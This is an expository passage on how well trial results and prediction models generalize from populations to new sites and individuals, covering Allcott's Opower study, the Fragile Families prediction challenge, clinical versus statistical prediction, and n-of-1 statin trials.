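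Deaton and Cartwright objected that Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure, which trials were meant to make unnecessary. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed their attack on the supremacy of trials but rejected this objection. He argued that a trial deals with the unknown reasons why some people choose a treatment and others do not, whereas applying its result elsewhere involves differences between populations. Researchers may know a good deal about those differences even if they know nothing about why people choose a treatment. For example, they partly control whom they recruit, so they can often say how participants differ from everyone else.

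Pearl adds that the rules for selection diagrams are complete, meaning that if they yield no formula for the effect in the target, no other method can produce one without further assumptions. An analyst who finds the assumptions too strong must therefore replace them with others. Pearl considers the problem of generalizing "solved" in this mathematical sense.

Pearl is right that the assumptions are different, and they can be much less demanding than a complete causal account. An analyst can reweight by age without knowing why age matters, but she has to be right that nothing else relevant differs between the two places. Proving that she needs this assumption doesn't show that it is true. California's officials could have drawn a diagram without an arrow to teacher quality and, with no mathematical error, derived the wrong formula from it. The two sides are closer than they appear in the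 exchange, since Pearl quotes with approval Cartwright's 1989 slogan, "No causes in, no causes out".

### The extrapolator's circle

Checking the assumptions may lead to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply a trial's result to a new place, we need to know that the place is similar enough. But if finding that out means learning how the intervention works there, we may already know its effect there and no longer need the original trial. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, sees many problems in language model research as questions about this kind of extrapolation.

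Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages of the mechanism that matter most. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould on spoiled food. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in several animal species, but its strength varied greatly because the species process it differently. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of liver cancer. Scientists therefore wanted to know whether the animal results applied to humans.

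The poison goes through a series of chemical changes in the body before it can cause cancer. Steel argues that scientists can compare humans and animals at a late stage that any effect must pass through, which he calls a bottleneck, instead of checking every change. If exposure produces the same change at the bottleneck in both, any differences at earlier stages did not stop the process. If it doesn't, the animal result may not apply to humans. Scientists can therefore avoid the circle by combining partial knowledge of humans with full knowledge of animals.

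Khosrowi objects that this works mainly for causes that are already present in the target. People had been eating mouldy food for a long time, so scientists could study its traces in them. A government considering a new programme has no such traces. Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one country. The nets work only if people hang them, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in the new country has ever received a net, its health records can't show whether people would hang them. Handing out nets to find out would mean trying the intervention there, which seems to lead back into the circle.

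Khosrowi suggests using other kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents and local experts what people would do with a free net. The answers may be unreliable, especially if people expect something in return for the right one, and they won't show how many malaria cases the nets would prevent. But they could reveal that the plan will fail, or give some support to the assumptions behind reweighting.

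The objection seems less damaging if the government can run a small test. It could give nets to fifty households and return a month later to see how many were hanging. Measuring the effect on malaria might take thousands of households and a full season, so the government would still need the earlier trial for the rest of the prediction. The circle is a serious problem only when the uncertain step is as hard to study as the final outcome. Even with a pilot, Steel's method can support the claim that something is a cause in the new place, but not a claim about how large its effect will be.

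### How well early sites predict later ones

Running trials in many places gives some idea of how much an intervention's effect varies from place to place. Suppose the true effects at twenty sites average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 4. If the sites follow a bell curve and a new site is like a random draw from the same group, its effect will probably lie between about −3 and 13. More trials would make the estimate of the average more precise without narrowing this range.

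However, new sites are seldom like random draws, because the places that try something first tend to have reasons for doing so. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured the consequences in an unusually large set of trials. The American company Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave tips for reducing it. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households.

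Allcott used the first ten sites to predict the average effect in the next 101. The conditions were favourable, because the first ten trials covered 508,000 households across the country and Allcott could adjust for recorded differences between their households and later ones. Even so, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. For comparison, press coverage at the time put the savings at around 2% of energy use. In a national programme, the prediction error would be worth between $560 million and $920 million of electricity.

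The gap arose partly because utilities often began with the households that used the most energy, which had more to save, and extended the programme to others later. Richer and more environmentally minded areas also adopted it sooner, and their residents responded more strongly. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, Allcott's measures of these attitudes included education, voting patterns and the share of hybrid cars. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and had smaller effects, perhaps because their customers took less notice of their utility.

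Allcott's predictions would have been unbiased only if the early sites were as good as a random sample of all sites after adjusting for the recorded differences. In a selection diagram, every path from S to energy savings would run through those differences. That assumption failed, and having half a million households could not make up for it, because they came from only ten sites that had chosen to go first. Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials would allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the sites also differ in unmeasured ways.

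Allcott found that trials from other places were still a better guide to a site's effect than a non-randomized study at the site itself. The trials got the direction of the effect right on average, and a utility could reasonably have expected some savings, though less than the early results suggested.

Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine. Two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it effective. But death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have been better off with drugs. A patient deciding whether to have the operation would want to know her own hospital's record as well as the trial result.

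Development programmes vary more than Opower's reports, because different organizations run them in very different countries. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared the results of many studies of such programmes and found large differences in effect. The data came from AidGrade, a research organization Vivalt founded to collect them. *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, also by Vivalt, describes an early version of the project. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 AidGrade estimates of how payments to parents affect school attendance. They ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, but all except four were positive. A government could therefore be fairly confident that payments would raise attendance, but not about the size of the increase.

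A forum post, also called *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quotes figures from an early draft of Vivalt's paper. For the average combination of intervention and outcome, 37% of studies found a statistically significant benefit, 58% found nothing significant and 5% found significant harm. After a study that found a significant benefit, there was a 61% chance that the next would find nothing significant. So at most 39% of the next studies found a significant benefit, barely more than the 37% for all studies.

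Significance is a poor measure of whether two studies agree, so this doesn't show that one study is almost useless for predicting another. If a programme had exactly the same effect everywhere, and each study were large enough to detect it only 39% of the time, 61% of the studies that followed a success would still find nothing significant. The variation in effect sizes is better evidence that results differ between places, although some of that variation is due to chance.

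Vivalt found that some of the variation was predictable. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size. Governments may take on harder tasks or work in different places, but an experiment in Kenya suggests that the organization itself matters. Tessa Bold and colleagues ran parallel trials of the same intervention there, with a charity managing one version and the government the other, and the government's version did worse. A ministry that wants to copy a charity's successful project should therefore expect a smaller effect, and trials run by other governments may be a better guide than the charity's trial.

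## Prediction models checked against individual outcomes

Researchers can check a forecast of a person's outcome, even though they can't observe an individual effect. If a model gives people a 30% chance of a heart attack within ten years, researchers can wait ten years and count the heart attacks. A single result can't show whether 30% was right for that person, but many results together show how informative the forecasts were about individuals.

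Besides calibration, a model can be checked for discrimination, which is how well it ranks people who will have the outcome above those who won't. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 100 of them will have a heart attack within ten years. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. A better model might sort the same people into three groups.

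| Predicted risk | People | Have a heart attack | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| 12% | 400 | 48 | 352 |
| 32% | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

This model is also perfectly calibrated, and it does discriminate. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Here the model ranks the equivalent of 64,000 of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is about 0.71. Researchers use the same measure for forecasts of whether a student will drop out or whether an AI system will complete a given task.

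Yet the model is little help in predicting whether any one visitor will have a heart attack. In the highest-risk group, 68 of the 100 people never have one, and the other two groups account for 68 of the 100 heart attacks overall. A doctor who had to answer yes or no for each person would say no every time, with or without the model, because no group's risk exceeds 50%.

Real scores can separate people less well than this. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a person's risk of a disease. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* examined 926 such scores. For coronary artery disease, if doctors set the threshold so that 5% of people who don't develop the disease test positive, the median score identifies only 12% of those who do. A positive result raises the estimate of a person's ten-year risk from about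 5% to about 11%.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The largest test of individual forecasts in social science used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the test as a competition, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected by interviewers between the child's birth and age nine. For half the families, entrants also received six outcomes from when the child was 15. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families, whose results the organizers withheld. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

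The organizers scored each entry by comparing its squared errors with those from giving every family the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best score for each outcome. The last column below converts this score into the reduction in typical error (the square root of the mean squared error).

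| Outcome | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Family's material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's grade point average | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver's job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver's layoff | 0.03 | 2% |

A simple model did almost as well as the winning entries and better than many others. It used only four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a close substitute, measured at age nine.

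The design makes it hard to blame the result on one team's methods. The teams worked in different ways, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them brought no substantial improvement. The models also tended to fail on the same families. All of them failed to identify children with unusually high or low grades and families who were evicted. Agreement among several of these models would have given a social worker little reason to trust them more.

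R² tends to be low for uncommon events, though, even when a model separates people at higher and lower risk. The three-group heart attack model has an R² of only about 0.08, although people in its top group have eight times the risk of those in the bottom group. So a low R² for eviction means that nobody could predict which families would lose their homes, but the models might still have separated families at higher and lower risk.

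### Why the predictions failed

To find out what the data had missed, some of the organizers went back to the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), by Ian Lundberg and colleagues, combines the interviews with a standard division of prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from people who look identical in the data but have different outcomes, so even a perfect algorithm would have it. Learning error is the gap between what the model predicts for such people and their true average outcome. As Lundberg told Nautilus, an algorithm with very many variables can learn the wrong pattern.

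The researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 families, speaking to the young person and the main caregiver separately. The interviews covered the young person's life from birth to about 18, according to *Studying Social Inequality with Data Science*, a set of course slides on the project. Salganik and Edin use three of these young people to illustrate three sources of irreducible error.

| Young person | Predicted grade average | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
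|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died and her mother became depressed and withdrawn |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt supported her and her mother |
| Hennessy | 2.71 | 1.25 | Constant conflict with her mother left her unable to concentrate at school |

Bella's case is an example of a feature that nobody could have measured in time, since a survey can't record a death that hasn't happened yet. The surveys could have included questions about the help Lola received, but they didn't. They did include questions for children about their relationships with their parents, but the answers did not capture how bad Hennessy's relationship was.

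These explanations are plausible, but they rely on hindsight. Some children lose a father and keep their grades up, and a researcher who interviewed them might credit a kind aunt. One of the two interviewers worked without knowing how the predictions had turned out, which guards against some of this hindsight. Forty interviews still can't show how much of the error each source accounts for. They also can't rule out a large learning error, because the teams had about six times as many variables as families to learn from.

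*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), a response to the study, objects to calling any outcome unpredictable without saying what information the forecaster has. Better questions might have helped with Lola and Hennessy, and a survey at 14 might have helped with Bella. The competition therefore doesn't establish a limit on how well anyone could predict a child's grades. But its data were far richer than what most schools or welfare agencies have, and an agency that promises accurate forecasts from poorer records should have to show that they are accurate.

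### What an individual score adds

Forecasts that are inaccurate for individuals can still help an institution decide whom to support first. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used over 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate that student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared its forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them.

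The state's system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group. Even in the high-risk group, just under 70% did. Perdomo and colleagues contrast the system's success with the disappointing results for other life outcomes, but the contrast depends partly on the measure used. A new model they built from the same facts had an AUC of 0.86 but an R² of only 0.18, about the same as the best forecast of grades in the Fragile Families competition.

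The scores were poorly calibrated and underestimated students' chances of graduating. The error was larger for white students, so it also distorted the ranking. Among students who had an 80% chance of graduating, white students received scores of around 35% and non-white students around 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

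Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the student's surroundings, such as the size of the school year group, its average test scores and local incomes. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the other group. Schools in Wisconsin are so segregated by income and race that knowing a student's school and district reveals much of what the individual records contain.

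Whether seven percentage points is a small difference depends on how help such as tutoring works. Perdomo and colleagues assume that it adds the same amount, say five points, to the chances of anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate, so helping 100 students from either group would produce five more graduates. If it instead prevented a quarter of the failures, it would produce about ten more graduates per hundred students in the first group and eight in the second. The individual records also raised the AUC by 0.08, which is a substantial improvement in ranking.

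The simpler model also can't help a counsellor choose among the students in one school, because it gives them all nearly the same score. A counsellor who relied on it could overlook a struggling student in a successful district. But a state could do without individual scores when deciding which schools should get more money.

Neither model predicts who would benefit from help. The simpler model selected students with better test scores and attendance than the full model did, so its students may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. The only direct evidence on benefit comes from comparing students just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label, who were almost identical apart from the label. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. It is also unclear how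 schools responded to the label. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without prescribing how schools should act on the scores or systematically recording what they did.

### New patients and rival scores

The Wisconsin models were tested on students from the same state as those they were trained on. Doctors often want to use a model on patients from somewhere else. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how well that works for schizophrenia, using data on 1,513 patients from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs. Its models used 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict which patients would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks.

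They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The ones it was built on | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Others from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Those in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
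| Those in the fifth trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The first drop, from 0.72 to 0.60, is ordinary overfitting, which also affected the machine-learning models of aspirin's effects. The second drop is more worrying because many researchers stop after testing a model on held-out patients from the same study. A hospital relying on such a test would expect modest accuracy but get almost none.

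Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons. The patients may have differed too much between trials, which included teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode of illness. The trials may not have recorded the right things, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial recruited and treated people. Such details are the same for everyone within a trial, so a model trained on that trial can't learn their influence. Differences between patients can't be the whole explanation, since the models did little better when they were trained on one trial and tested on a very similar one.

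The study doesn't rule out useful prediction in psychiatry. The trials were small for models with so many variables, and one had usable data from only 99 patients, 24 of whom went into remission. Accuracy was 0.60 even within a trial, so there was little predictive accuracy to carry over to other trials. The models also predicted whether patients would improve, rather than how much the drug would help them.

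A patient's forecast may depend on which model the doctor uses, even when the models perform equally well on the same large population. Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 genetic scores for 171,095 Americans. By AUC and Brier score, 46 of them were practically equivalent. But 20% of participants were in the riskiest 5% according to at least one score and in the safest 5% according to another. Agreement between the scores was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect. In two other groups of patients, different sets of scores were equivalent, and those scores also disagreed about individuals.

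With 46 scores, each person has many chances of an extreme result, so the 20% figure is less bad than it sounds. If the scores had ranked people at random, over 80% of participants would have had scores at both extremes. The test of equivalence was also lenient. Abramowitz and colleagues added each score to a model that already included age and sex, which predict heart disease well, so a weak score and a better one could produce similar overall results.

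Even two scores can disagree. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared two scores each for breast cancer, high blood pressure and dementia. The two had almost the same AUC for each condition but often disagreed about which individuals were at high risk. At least a fifth of the genetic variants in the older score had no counterpart in the newer one. Each score captures only part of a person's inherited risk, and two scores can capture different parts and still be equally accurate overall. Roth and Tolbert argue that such disagreements can be used to correct the models, but a patient who has bought one commercial test won't know that another would have given a different answer.

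### Formulas and experts

A weak formula may still give the best forecast available. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts with simple statistical rules. The outcomes included success in training, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In all but one study, the rules did about as well as the experts or better.

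Later reviews confirmed the pattern with far more data. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the two were about equal in the rest. Experience didn't remove the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, even though one would expect an interview to show what makes a person different.

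One advantage of a formula is that it always produces the same forecast from the same facts, whereas a doctor may weigh them differently from one day to the next. Another is that researchers set its weights using known outcomes, while many experts never learn how their cases turned out. But a formula can forecast better than every expert in a hospital and still be wrong about many patients. It can also only be expected to outperform experts among people like those it was built on, and the schizophrenia trials suggest that this group can be narrow.

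Meehl also described when to ignore the formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We would no longer trust the 90% figure. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it probably included none. Even without statistics on such cases, we can predict that he will probably stay at home because we know how a broken leg affects people.

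Experts too often decide that a case is an exception to the formula. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts and is right 80% of the time. An expert who reverses 100 of its forecasts at random will correct about 20 errors and create about 80 new ones. The expert improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversed forecasts were wrong.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl describe a study that compared clinicians with a statistical rule for detecting progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. The rule classified 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 58% for experienced clinicians and 63% for inexperienced ones. When the clinicians could see the rule's answer, the experienced group's accuracy rose to 75% and the inexperienced group's to 68%, both lower than if they had always followed the rule.

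Evidence from real decisions is similar. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose their exceptions no better than chance. The other 10% performed better, so some people can recognize real exceptions, but a court would have to track the results of each judge's overrides to identify them.

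Most individual facts are also less decisive than a broken leg. A teacher who knew that Bella's father had died would have been right to expect grades below the model's prediction of 3.06. But the teacher could not have known from the death alone whether to expect 2.8 or 1.5. The teacher would also have needed to know how other bereaved children had fared, or enough about Bella's home to see that her mother could no longer support her.

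## Repeated experiments on one person

A patient with a recurring complaint can sometimes find out what a treatment does for her by trying it more than once. In an n-of-1 trial, one person receives the treatment and its comparator several times in random order. Each period happens only once, so nobody observes both of her potential outcomes for it. But if the periods are alike apart from the treatment and ordinary fluctuation, those without the treatment show roughly how she would have felt without it in the others.

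### How the trial works

Suppose a woman with chronic knee pain wants to know whether a new painkiller helps her. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, a review of the method, advises first checking whether this kind of trial suits the question and then choosing the outcome to measure. She decides to rate her pain every evening from 0 to 50.

She and her doctor plan four pairs of two-week periods. In each pair, she takes the drug for one period and a placebo for the other, in an order decided by a coin toss. The order has to be random because her knee may be getting better or worse anyway. If she always took the placebo first, a gradual recovery would look like a benefit of the drug. *Blueprint for clinical N-of-1 strategies with off-label precision treatments in monogenic epilepsies*, a guide for doctors treating rare genetic epilepsies, calls for at least two such cycles, with as many periods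 on the treatment as on the comparator. It generally recommends a placebo over a second active drug. If two drugs give the same result, the doctor can't easily tell whether both work or neither does.

A pharmacist packs the drug and the placebo in identical capsules and keeps the code, so that neither the woman nor her doctor knows which she is taking. Blinding is especially important here, according to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, because participants often help design the trial, record their own results and want it to go well. Even the colour of a capsule can matter, because someone who prefers blue pills may really feel better on them. That person could sensibly keep taking blue pills, but the benefit is no reason to recommend the drug to anyone else.

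Because the drug may still be acting when the next period begins, the woman can leave a gap between periods, called a washout, or ignore the scores from the first few days of each period. At the end, the pharmacist reveals the code, and the doctor subtracts one average score from the other within each pair of periods.

| Pair | Taken first | Pain on placebo | Pain on drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
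| 1 | Drug | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | Placebo | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | Placebo | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| 4 | Drug | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Mean | | 27.25 | 21.25 | 6 |

The drug did better in every pair, but an ineffective drug would do so by chance one time in 16. A 95% confidence interval from these four differences alone runs from about 1 point worse to 13 points better.

### Separating a person's response from noise

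Repeating a treatment lets researchers tell a stable response from a fortnight that happened to go well. In the earlier headache example, treating everyone a second time would distinguish between the two explanations that fit a single count of responders.

| | Better both times | Better once | Better neither time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 70% always feel better | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Everyone feels better 70% of the time | 49% | 42% | 9% |

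Researchers would need the same figures for a placebo to know how much of the improvement was due to the pill.

The same reasoning applies to scores. The difference in one pair is the person's true effect plus noise from other things that changed in those weeks. Let v be the variance of true effects between people and s the variance of one paired difference around a person's own true effect. If many people each complete one pair, their results have a variance of v + s. A total of 20 might mean that people respond very differently, or that they all respond alike but their pain fluctuates a lot. If each person completes several pairs, the variation among one person's own pairs gives an estimate of s. Subtracting the noise from the variation between people then gives an estimate of v.

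If v is 4 and s is 16, most of the variation in single pairs is noise. Someone who did 10 points better than average in her first pair should expect to do only 2 points better than average in her second.

### Combining personal and population results

The woman with knee pain now has two estimates of her individual effect. Her own trial gives 6 points. Suppose that trials in other people with the same condition found an average effect of 1 point. Her own result has an error variance of s/k, where k is the number of pairs. The population average, used as a guess about her, has an error variance of v, because that is how widely true effects vary around it. The best compromise weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, which gives:

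weight on her own result = v / (v + s/k)

combined estimate = weight × own result + (1 − weight) × population mean

With v = 4, s = 16 and k = 4, the weight is 4 / (4 + 4), or one half, and the combined estimate is 3.5 points. This is Kahneman and Tversky's corrected forecast again, except that c now comes from the data.

| Pairs completed | Weight on own result | Combined estimate if her own average is 6 |
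|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

The combined estimate is also more precise. After four pairs, each separate estimate has a standard error of 2 points, while the combined one has a standard error of about 1.4. If true effects and noise both follow bell curves, her effect probably lies between about 0.7 and 6.3 points, so the drug probably helps her.

*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) calls this approach partial pooling and contrasts it with analysing each person separately. It also quotes Todd Rose's warning, from *The End of Average*, that an average can hide what is most important about an individual, and asks how pooling affects conclusions about one person. If the woman's true effect is 6, the formula will usually underestimate it. But the true effects of all the patients whose trials come out at 6 average only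 3.5, because many of them had a lucky run. She can't tell whether her own result was lucky without completing more pairs.

The formula also needs a population, so it brings back the reference class problem. Estimating v and s usually takes a series of n-of-1 trials. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026) deals with trials that count yes-or-no outcomes, such as days with and without pain. Such counts can vary more than they would if the days were independent and each had the same chance of pain. An analyst who overlooks the extra variation will underestimate s and trust the personal result too much.

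### Statins and their side effects

Many people give up statins because of muscle aches or tiredness, although placebo-controlled trials with over 80,000 participants found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) point out in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* that results from other people give little reassurance to a patient who has felt the symptoms. Their trial, SAMSON, therefore let 60 patients test themselves. All had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks, and none intended to restart.

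Each participant received twelve bottles in random order, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin (atorvastatin, 20 mg a day), four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable), and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

| | No tablet | Placebo | Statin |
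|---|---|---|---|
| Mean symptom score | 8.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.7 to 11.3 | 12.1 to 18.7 | 13.0 to 19.6 |
| Months in which participants stopped early | – | 38 of 221 (17%) | 46 of 213 (22%) |

Participants did feel worse on statins than on nothing, but they felt almost as bad on placebo. Harm that comes from expecting harm is called a nocebo effect. Howard and colleagues measured it by dividing the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin:

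nocebo ratio = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

On average, about 90% of the symptoms that came with statin tablets also came with placebo tablets. The empty bottles were essential to this result because, with only statin and placebo months, equal scores might have meant that participants had the same aches all year, whatever they took.

The result does not rule out some effect of the drug itself. The gap between statin and placebo was 0.9 points, and its p-value of 0.39 implies a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 3. An average effect of 3 points would be small on a 100-point scale, but it would be more than a third of the 8-point difference between statin months and months without tablets.

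Patients who feel better within days of stopping a statin often conclude that it caused their symptoms. SAMSON also tested this reasoning. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when participants stopped the statin, and on 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. Relief is evidence that the statin caused the symptoms only if it is more likely after stopping the statin than after stopping the placebo, and it was not. The severity of symptoms on starting tablets didn't distinguish the statin from the placebo either. Patients were often right that the tablets made them feel ill, but they couldn't tell from these patterns whether the drug was the cause.

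Timing can mislead patients even without a nocebo effect. People tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and would probably improve anyway, and to restart it when they feel well and would probably get worse anyway. A random schedule prevents this, unlike the unplanned stopping and restarting in many case reports.

Averages over 60 people don't show what happened to each of them. Howard and colleagues report that some participants had hardly any symptoms all year, although they had previously given up statins as intolerable. Others had severe symptoms in every kind of month, and others felt similarly ill on statin and placebo. One participant, who later withdrew, had extreme symptoms in the second and third statin months but not in the first. That might be a real reaction to the drug or a coincidence, and three statin months are too few to tell.

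Howard and colleagues originally planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each person. This failed because some participants felt no worse on the statin than on nothing, so the calculation divided by a number that was close to zero or negative. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62 to 67. The researchers therefore pooled the scores before calculating a ratio. The trial was designed to give personal answers, but its main result was a group figure, although each participant also saw their own data.

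Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had stopped some tablets early during the trial because of their symptoms. There was no comparison group, so their personal results may not have been the only reason they restarted. The participants were also unusually willing to take part, since 222 of the 308 patients the researchers considered declined to attend screening, according to the published report.

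*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) describes StatinWISE, a larger series of n-of-1 trials. It recruited 200 people, through British general practices, who had stopped statins because of muscle symptoms or were considering stopping. Each spent three two-month periods on the same statin and dose as in SAMSON and three on placebo, in random order. They rated their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 during the last week of each period, when any effect of the previous tablets should have worn off.

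Among the 151 people who reported symptom scores for both statin and placebo periods, symptoms were 0.11 points lower on the statin, with a 95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher. Eighteen people withdrew because of intolerable muscle symptoms during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period. Of the 200 participants, 86 didn't finish, and they may have included some of the people most sensitive to the drug.

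The 113 people who finished the trial and attended a final discussion received their own results. Seventeen of them (15%) had scored at least one point worse on the statin, and their doctors told them that it might be contributing to their symptoms. This caution was justified because, if chance alone gave individual differences in score a standard deviation of 1 point, 16% of people would pass that threshold even if the statin affected nobody. With a population average close to zero, the weighting formula would also move these 17 estimates towards zero. Nine of the 17 planned to restart the statin, as did 65 of the other 96.

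### Variation between people and within one person

Most research on symptoms and behaviour compares many people at one time instead of following one person over time. The two approaches give the same results if the process is ergodic, meaning that variation between people matches variation within one person over time. Ergodicity requires that the process be the same in everyone (homogeneity) and that its averages and variation stay constant (stationarity).

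The psychologist Ellen Hamaker illustrates the difference with typing. Suppose two typists each copy a page twice.

| | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, at ease | 40 | 10 |
| Novice, hurrying | 50 | 12 |
| Expert, at ease | 70 | 4 |
| Expert, hurrying | 80 | 6 |

Faster typists make fewer errors than slower typists, but each typist makes more errors when typing faster. If a manager learned from a survey that faster typists are more accurate and told a novice to speed up, the novice would make more errors.

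Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, looked for such differences in six earlier studies that had measured the same people dozens or hundreds of times. They calculated correlations across all the people on one occasion, repeated this for many occasions, and then calculated the same correlations within each person over time.

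| Measurements | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation between persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Positive and negative mood, in depressed patients | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |

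Individual correlations between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. Someone at the lower end does not worry more on days when she is more depressed, even though depressed people in the study tended to be worriers.

The group figures for the first three rows are high partly because that study combined 43 people who had an anxiety or depressive disorder with 35 healthy people. Patients score higher than healthy people on both depression and worry, which creates a strong correlation across the whole group even if the two feelings rise and fall fairly independently in each person. Hamaker, in *cross sectional correlation*, gives the general rule that a correlation across people at one time mixes the correlation between their long-term averages with the correlation between their temporary ups and downs. If stable differences between people account for half the variance of both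 measurements, the two correlations count equally, so values of 0.8 between people and 0.4 within them would appear as 0.6 in a one-time survey.

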